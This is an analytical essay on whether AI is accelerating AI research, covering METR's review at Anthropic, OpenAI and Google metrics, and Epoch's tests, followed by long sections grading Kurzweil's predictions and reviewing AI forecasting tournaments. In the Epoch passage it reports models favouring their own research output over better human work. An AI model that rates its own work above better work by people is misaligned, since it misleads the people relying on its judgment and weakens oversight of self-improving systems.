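The most detailed evidence for acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They examined data on unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the pace were 1.3 or three times the old one.

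The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes internal tests and models. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

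Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published index may therefore be only part of the case for acceleration, but readers cannot judge how strong the rest is.

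Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR depends on the goodwill of AI companies for future access, and one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be progressing quickly. But Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic therefore also had a reason to report a figure below two.

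According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company conceded that the factor might already be above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July 15. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expected, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

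### One jump or a lasting change

A new training method could double the pace of AI progress once without starting an intelligence explosion, and the two are hard to tell apart on a graph covering only one year.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026, in the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic's speed-up may be a single change of this kind. On the Epoch index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Because each doubling happened at a different company, the two don't combine into a fourfold speed-up for the industry. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

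This explanation fits the public data well, and few people credited AI assistants with the 2024 speed-up, because the assistants were too weak then. A flaw in the index is also a less likely cause, because a distorted scale would make both companies' lines bend at the same score, and they bent at quite different scores and on different dates. A second acceleration at a company that has already had one would count strongly against nostalgebraist's view.

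METR's own figures allow for a smaller speed-up. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a sudden jump with the release of Anthropic's larger Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

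Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in the underlying rate. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue along the steeper line. Those models do make a pure jump unlikely, but they are still consistent with a jump combined with a smaller acceleration, or with a one-time change in the rate. Progress does seem to have sped up, but one doubling of the pace doesn't show whether ideas are becoming harder to find fast enough to prevent another doubling.

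### How much of the research AI does

The companies also measure how much work AI does for their researchers. These figures are larger than the index, but most measure activity rather than progress.

For every day its researchers worked, OpenAI ran AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents ran. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full workday to the total.

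Anthropic reported about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, though he stresses that some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose researchers split their time evenly between writing code and other work, such as deciding what to test, and each project needs both in fixed proportion. Even if coding became instant, they could complete only twice as many projects. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that much of the extra code is for projects nobody would have bothered with before.

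METR (2026) found the same effect in a survey of technical workers. The workers estimated that AI made them about three times as fast at their tasks but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. People take on extra tasks because AI can do them quickly, but many of those tasks are not worth much. The workers' estimates may also be too high, because people may overrate a tool they enjoy.

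A controlled experiment would be more reliable, but it has become difficult to run. METR (2026) asked software developers to submit tasks, then allowed AI on only some of them. Some developers held back the tasks AI would have helped with most. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore tends to underestimate how much AI helps, and the problem grows as developers become less willing to work without it.

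OpenAI has also published a success rate, which comes closer to measuring useful work. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models.

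OpenAI sells coding agents, so it benefits commercially from a rising success rate, and its staff chose the tasks and defined success. Their choice of tasks could bias the trend upward if they learned which tasks suit the agents, or downward if they began assigning harder ones.

The time-horizon formula allows a rough comparison with METR's tests. If the typical task takes three hours and k is 1, the 23% success rate in March corresponds to a horizon of about 55 minutes, and the 46% rate in October to about two and a half hours. The horizon therefore doubled about every 140 days, close to METR's figure of 131 days for models since 2023. But even the October horizon is far below the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February. OpenAI's everyday research seems to be harder for AI than a carefully specified test of the same length. Measurements from only two months can't show whether improvement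 is speeding up.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, whereas the 46% refers to agents working alone. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks and people still choose what to work on.

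### Google's steady trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

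Google competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had little commercial reason to appear slower than them. But it did have a reason to reassure regulators that people remained in control. Google's finding, like Anthropic's, also relies on an internal index that outsiders can't inspect.

A few weeks later, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He was explaining his company's success in an interview, so his remark is weaker evidence than a measurement.

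Both statements can be true. AI could contribute a great deal while progress stays on its earlier trend, if its help only makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. Google may also have sped up after the period it measured. Still, its result shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without measurably speeding up, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the pace of progress.

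### Work without clear answers

General AI would also have to do well at work where success is hard to define. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on such work, using tasks from its own research. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met that standard.

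GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score roughly the same on the Epoch index. This 17-point gap suggests that the index misses much of what matters in practice. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, however, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to improve itself.

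METR found something similar when it asked models to design tests of AI ability. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

Both groups judged work much like their own, and people may be strict with a machine that could replace them. Epoch's result is more credible because it casts doubt on the usefulness of the index that Epoch itself publishes. Neither experiment shows that AI has stopped improving at judgment, since each tested it at only one point in time. A model at 82% of a professional standard may be close to meeting it.

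### Computing power, money and energy

Some of the recent progress comes from spending more on compute. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but compute was already growing quickly, and the earlier pace of progress depended on that growth. If compute growth slowed, AI research would have to speed up just to maintain the current pace.

Using AI for research is expensive as well. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but it could otherwise use the chips to serve customers or train the next model.

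Investors will fund AI only while they expect a return. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. He points out that combined growth can speed up even if no single company's growth does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

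Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed by late 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the second. At that rate revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year, but the company had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that the Bank warned AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

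Data-centre power grows more slowly than revenue or time horizons. Experts expected it to rise 2.6-fold between 2024 and 2030, or about 17% a year.

### What the trends imply for general AI

The time horizon is the only one of these measures that can be compared with a person's job. The table shows when AI would reach a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, starting either from METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 or from the two and a half hours that OpenAI's success rate implies.

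| Doubling time | From 12 hours in February 2026 | From 2.5 hours in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | February 2029 |
| 131 days | September 2028 | March 2030 |
| 196 days | January 2030 | December 2031 |

The dates fall on both sides of Kurzweil's 2029, and the latest is less than three years after it. His date is therefore compatible with steady progress at the measured rates and does not require an intelligence explosion. The difference between METR's tests and OpenAI's everyday research shifts the dates by one to two years, about as much as a moderate change in the doubling time.

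These would not be dates for general AI, because the tasks come from software and AI research, and a 50% success rate would be unacceptable in most jobs. If AI improves more slowly at judgment than at tasks with clear answers, it could complete a year's worth of programming well before it could run a research group. Epoch's and METR's results make this likely, though they can't show how much time would pass between the two.

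The table could also be too conservative. An AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be long enough for it to do worse than they do. Before AI reached that point, its horizon would have to grow faster than any steady exponential, even if its underlying ability improved at a constant pace. A sudden rise in time horizons could therefore come from AI approaching human reliability on long tasks rather than from AI research accelerating.

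## How accurate Kurzweil's earlier predictions were

The trends measured so far are compatible with human-level AI in 2029, but they can't confirm it. Kurzweil's supporters often cite his record as another reason to believe the date. People who have graded his predictions have scored their accuracy anywhere from 7% to 86%. The graders mostly agree about which technologies existed in a given year, but disagree about what his sentences mean, how many predictions they contain, and how late a prediction can come true and still count.

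Most of the graded predictions come from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which also describes life in 2009 and 2019.

### Kurzweil's own count

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct" (likely to come true within the next year or two), 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%.

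He was partly answering critics who had picked out a handful of failures. His complaint was fair, because listing three hits and five misses from a book with more than a hundred predictions doesn't measure its accuracy. But his own count had changed. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, reports that in an earlier reply to a blogger, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and considered 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct.

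### What volunteers found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wanted a more independent assessment. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he first graded ten randomly chosen 2009 predictions himself. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale.

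*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes how the volunteers graded the statements. Each volunteer worked through them in a random order and graded at least ten. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, which allowed two extra years. The volunteers made 531 judgements, about three per statement.

In 2020, another 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. They made 3,078 judgements, and 24 of the volunteers graded the whole list.

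| Judgement | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | over 50% |

Of the judgements on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For 2019, only 24% were true or weakly true. His accuracy fell steeply when he predicted twenty years ahead instead of ten.

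These are percentages of judgements, not predictions. One volunteer graded all 172 statements for 2009 and so supplied almost a third of the judgements, but giving every volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point. A second group, working through a website where volunteers earn points, was harsher, judging 30% of the 2009 statements true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues consider this result less rigorous because nobody randomised the order of the statements.

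Averaging the grades for each statement makes the 2019 predictions look less accurate than pooling all the grades does. Three of the 105 statements had an average closest to "true", while 32 had an average closest to "false". The volunteers also disagreed a good deal, most of all over the claim that computation would be so widespread that a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. Whether that was true in 2019 depends on which students the grader has in mind and what "rarely" means.

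Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific. For example, Kurzweil said that people would combine idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers. Random guessing would not get half of such predictions right, because they are not yes-or-no questions with even odds. But there is no good baseline, because that would require knowing what other people expected in 1999. In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, one reader remembered noting in the book's margins, while in high school, which predictions seemed right. A few hundred copies annotated this way would be more useful for judging how impressive 42% is than more grading in hindsight.

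### The score of 7%

In 2022, a software engineer checked the claim that Kurzweil was right 86% of the time. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the figure and pointed to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. The engineer graded that list as it stood when Diamandis cited it and found four correct predictions among the 59 he was willing to grade, or 7%. Including a few arguable cases would raise the score to seven of 62, or 11%.

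The engineer held Kurzweil to his exact wording, so when a prediction joined two claims with "and", both had to be true. Kurzweil had predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, would both be in wide use by 2019. The engineer marked this wrong, although the half about neural networks was one of the most important predictions anyone could have made about computing in 1999.

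He also left out predictions that he thought had no clear meaning. One was that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. He accepted that this was technically true but objected that a computer's peak speed is a poor guide to its performance. Kurzweil had marked the same prediction correct, citing graphics cards that cost about $500. Excluding it removed a numerical forecast that came directly from Kurzweil's theory.

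Much of the difference between 7% and 42% comes from the choice of predictions and the lack of partial credit. More than half of the predictions on Wikipedia's list were for 2019, and Kurzweil did worse on those. The volunteers gave their top grade, "true", in 27% of judgements for 2009 and 12% for 2019, so a mixed list would have scored between those figures if only that grade had counted. The engineer's stricter reading lowered the score further. He was the only grader, so we can't tell how closely another strict reader would have agreed with him.

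### How the wording changes the score

Most of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42% comes from how people read and count the predictions. Lateness explains little of it. Kurzweil would still have scored 78% if the 12 predictions he called "essentially correct" had not counted as correct, and the volunteers also allowed two extra years.

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he graded the prediction correct. His evidence included phones in pockets, music players clipped to sleeves, computers in hearing aids and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He argued that any device with a processor that serves one person is a personal computer, and that he had only said such devices would be common. But a phone carried in a pocket is not embedded in the clothing.

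The book also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. Kurzweil called this essentially correct, counting the printer on a person's desk to get close to a dozen. He expected to pass that number soon by counting each processor core as a separate computer. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil uses "common" for anything people can buy and "typical" for anything that would not surprise them. Most readers would expect both words to mean much more.

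The dispute over three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, is also about how large a share counts as common, since the two sides agree about the market itself. Kurzweil had predicted that these chips would be "commonly used" in 2009, and he marked this correct because most image sensor chips already had stacked layers. He also cited a forecast that one important kind of three-dimensional chip would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. IEEE Spectrum cites a similar forecast as evidence that these chips were still a niche product.

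Graders also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true. Kurzweil scores 50% if these count as two predictions and 0% if they count as one. Some people in the discussion thought the sentence about local roads deserved separate credit because he had asserted it separately. Others replied that it only clarified the sentence before it. The second view seems better, because it was already obvious in 1999 that most local roads would stay conventional.

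Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also count against Kurzweil. All 34 volunteers who graded the 2019 list could mark its statements about virtual reality, and on five of them, everyone who answered chose "false". The five included his predictions that artificial touch would be fully convincing, that people would use it for medical examinations and sex, and that they would often prefer it even when a partner was nearby. The last two could hardly come true without the first. A grader who treated all five as one prediction would record one miss instead of five.

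His own count contains a similar run of hits. Kurzweil gave himself separate credit for predicting that:

- wireless networks would distribute books, music and films as files;
- a high-bandwidth wireless web would distribute digital media;
- people would download such media instantly to portable devices;
- most purchases of media would involve no physical object;
- shoppers would choose media in virtual malls and download it wirelessly.

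Kurzweil marked the fourth of these five predictions essentially correct and the other four correct. All five depended on the spread of online media and would probably have failed without it. His 147 predictions therefore amount to far fewer than 147 independent tests of his foresight.

Some of his correct predictions were also easy to make. He received credit for predicting that the United States would still be the world's economic leader. For 2019, the volunteers' top-rated statement was that the existence of a human underclass would still be an issue. Such claims may still deserve some credit, because hindsight makes many predictions look easier than they were. IEEE Spectrum avoids this problem in one case by checking what already existed when Kurzweil made his prediction. His admirers praise him for predicting in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach networks of libraries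 and information services. The portable part was more original than the network, because by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers through a national service called Minitel.

### Predictions that are hard to fail

Rennie argues more broadly that many of the predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". His main example comes from a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear." Taken literally, this was false. If it only meant that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it was already largely true in 2005, when people could buy a BlackBerry smartphone, so Kurzweil deserves no credit on either reading.

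The same problem affects his prediction that people would use computer displays built into eyeglasses. Kurzweil marked it correct because a few companies sold such displays and some military units used them, and he pointed out that he had never said they would be common. But pilots were already using helmet-mounted displays in 1999, so on a loose enough reading the prediction was true when he made it. A fair test must interpret the prediction as a claim that was not yet true and could have turned out false.

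Rennie's charge doesn't apply to everything in the book. Kurzweil's prediction that dictation software would produce most text by 2009 was worded clearly enough, and it was plainly wrong. He conceded this but still called it partially correct, because dictation apps had just become popular on phones. This generous grading supports Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that Kurzweil makes poor use of feedback, since a forecaster who records a clear miss as a partial success has less reason to change his method.

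### Where he was too early

Kurzweil was least accurate when he predicted that people would adopt new physical devices. He wrongly expected that by 2019, carbon nanotube chips would be the main computing hardware and people would routinely make phone calls with three-dimensional images. In 2020, a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but did much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps, for example, had recently become good enough for ordinary conversation. The methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect this, so Kurzweil seems to have predicted something that a cautious expert would have missed.

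The difference makes sense, because software can spread quickly through devices people already own. One dictation app reached the top of the iPhone rankings within days of its release in December 2009. A new kind of chip needs factories, and a medical implant needs years of trials. But the pattern is rough. Someone who searched the 2019 grades for a few underlying factors found that the strongest explained 14% of the variation, so the distinction between software and hardware leaves most of Kurzweil's hits and misses unexplained.

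Kurzweil has also pushed back his medical forecasts. In 2001, he predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, and by 2026 to 2032. However, he has not changed his date for human-level AI since 1999.

Some predictions depended on what people wanted more than on what technology could do. Kurzweil expected most teaching and meetings to take place remotely by 2019. The technology existed, but people preferred to meet in person. The pandemic briefly brought both predictions much closer to the truth in 2020, for reasons unrelated to his. He got no credit for this because the volunteers were instructed to judge the world of 2019.

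### Whether he is right but late

Kurzweil defends his late predictions by saying that the book specified decades, not exact years. He adds that his critics say the things he predicts are decades or centuries away, or will never happen, not that he is a few years early. If that is the disagreement, a prediction that comes true in 2012 instead of 2009 is much closer to his view than to theirs.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 supercomputers would reach 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain at the time. The IBM machine he cited as already running reached about a twentieth of that speed. IBM was building another that would reach the full speed, and planned to start it up in 2012. Kurzweil called his prediction essentially correct, while a critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong". Both had a case, since the prediction was only about three years early,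 but the machine already running fell far short of the predicted speed.

How much the delay matters depends on what the forecast is for. Kurzweil says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. By that standard, a three-year error can decide whether a company succeeds or goes bankrupt. IEEE Spectrum makes the same point about anyone who planned a business around his forecasts of self-driving cars or instant speech translation. Three years would matter much less to a government deciding whether to prepare for human-level AI at all.

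Some of his defenders say that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. This could mean that he is always about ten years early, or that everything takes twice as long as he expects. Both explanations fit the 2009 predictions equally well, because he made them ten years ahead. His predictions for 2019 would mostly come true by 2029 under the first explanation and by 2039 under the second. The person who proposed the second explanation gave it only a 25% chance of being right, and gave the first 15%.

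No single correction fits all of Kurzweil's predictions with clear dates. The supercomputer took about 13 years instead of ten, or 1.3 times as long. By the figures in *Halfway to the Singularity*, $1,000 bought as much computing in 2023 as his 2001 formula gives for about 2017, so progress he expected to take 16 years took 22, or about 1.4 times as long. But he was slightly too cautious about chess. He predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

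Predictions that came true after their deadlines are also weak evidence that Kurzweil was right but late. Most of his predictions, such as that a new device will exist, stay true once they come true, so his score is almost certain to rise as long as technology keeps advancing. The score of a vague forecaster who picked dates at random would rise in the same way. To show that Kurzweil has real insight into the order of events, his defenders would need to predict now which of his remaining failed predictions will come true next, and when.

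### From the record to 2029

These corrections give very different dates for human-level AI. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted it for 2029, so a ten-year delay would mean 2039, and doubling the thirty-year wait would mean 2059. Multiplying the wait by 1.3 or 1.4, the factors from computing hardware, would give 2038 or 2041. None of these is a serious forecast, because they treat human-level AI as an average item on a list that includes smart jewellery and virtual shopping malls, and they ignore developments in AI since 1999.

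For the same reason, none of the scores (86%, 42% or 7%) is the probability that he is right about 2029. They justify some doubt about any date he gives, especially since his accuracy fell as he looked further ahead. But as of late 2026, 2029 is only a few years away, and measurements of current AI systems are much better evidence than his correct prediction about wireless keyboards. Human-level AI also depends mainly on software, where his record is strongest. His 2045 prediction depends on tiny robots in the brain and vastly cheaper computing, so his record counts more heavily against that date.

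Armstrong and colleagues recommend giving more weight to Kurzweil's model of exponential trends than to his personal judgement. That is reasonable for predicting the price of computing, provided the model uses the slower doubling time measured since 2001. It is less useful for his prediction of human-level AI by 2029, which has always relied on his judgement of how much computing such AI needs.

How Kurzweil grades his own predictions also matters. The claim that AI will be able to do everything a person can do is the kind that led to arguments about his predictions for 2009. If AI in 2029 is better than people at mathematics and programming but unreliable at running a project, Kurzweil could call his prediction essentially correct and a strict grader could call it false. His bet with Mitchell Kapor is a better test, because they negotiated detailed rules for the Turing test and each put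 up money in 2002. Even so, Kurzweil has already described how he would interpret a loss. In his film about the singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor wins the bet, but Kurzweil argues that his vision of the future would still have been essentially correct.

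## How accurate forecasters of AI have been

One person's record can't show whether AI is hard to predict or that person is bad at predicting it. But other people have been forecasting AI since the 1950s. In recent years, researchers have also run tournaments that give skilled forecasters time to think and incentives to be accurate. The famous early predictions expected advances too soon. In the tournaments, forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability and overestimated slower changes, such as growth in computing power.

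### Early predictions

In 1950, Alan Turing expected that by 2000 a machine would fool about 30% of judges in his test. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Life magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. Good's hope for an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 dates from the same period.

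People remember these predictions because they failed, and only predictions with early dates could have failed by now. A 1970 prediction that human-level AI would take 200 years may be just as wrong, but nobody can prove it yet.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed the 95 of 257 published AI predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The dates were often fifty years apart. Predictors most often chose a date 15 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to seem important but so far off that few people will check whether the prediction came true. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these were also most often for 15 to 25 years ahead.

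Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, from data they had misread, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column headed "expert authority". The column recorded how each person had reached a date, but Armstrong and Sotala had read it as recording whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Hans Moravec therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by occupation.

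| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. Researchers in general AI expected human-level AI soonest, perhaps because people who think it is near are more likely to work on it. The table can't show who was right, since most of the predicted dates were still to come. Anyone who said "15 to 25 years" between 2005 and 2010 was predicting a date between 2020 and 2035. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, the people who happened to make that guess in those years will have been right, although the same guess had failed for decades.

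Armstrong and Sotala had a more general reason to expect poor predictions, which the spreadsheet error doesn't affect. Experts judge well when they soon learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts something twenty years ahead has to wait twenty years to find out. People are also fairly good at predicting how long steady work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Predictions based on computing power treat AI as steady work, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that forecasters who made them often didn't show that no new idea was needed.

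### The claim about lifetimes

A popular explanation of AI forecasts is that people expect great advances to arrive just in time for them to benefit. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. The dates they gave fell at about the time each of them would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

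Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. If the law held, the predicted dates should cluster around the predictors' expected years of death. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of that date, and the others were scattered on both sides.

This tests only a strict version of the law. Some people may still predict earlier dates because they hope to live to see human-level AI. Kurzweil will turn 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and he has said a great deal about wanting to live long enough. That could be a motive for choosing those dates, but it isn't evidence that they're wrong.

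### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts between June and October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

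Four of the outcomes concerned AI. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long texts. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to what happened, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

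| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were closely related. Language models improved much faster than most participants expected, which raised every score at once, so the results are closer to one big surprise than four. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. The participants also made their last changes to their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

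Participants in the same tournament expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

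The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have known more, but the results would look much the same if experts in any field tend to be optimistic about it, and AI happened to be the field where optimism was more accurate.

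Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. The typical member of the public would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile among the participants, so skill and incentives do help. But individual participants didn't beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions suited these formulas, since many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

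### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

A tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus covered a wider range of questions about AI, including benchmark scores, computing power, the number of papers in particular fields of AI, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risks, commissioned the questions in 2019, with prizes for accuracy. Metaculus combined its users' answers into one forecast for each question.

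Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. On average, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because opposite errors cancelled out. Metaculus underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and numbers of papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic measures, though this could be chance.

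Prieto warns against reading too much into the contrast. Some questions about computing power concerned a ranking of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do little AI work. The number of papers published in six months depends partly on conference deadlines. A forecaster could therefore have been right about AI but wrong about these measures.

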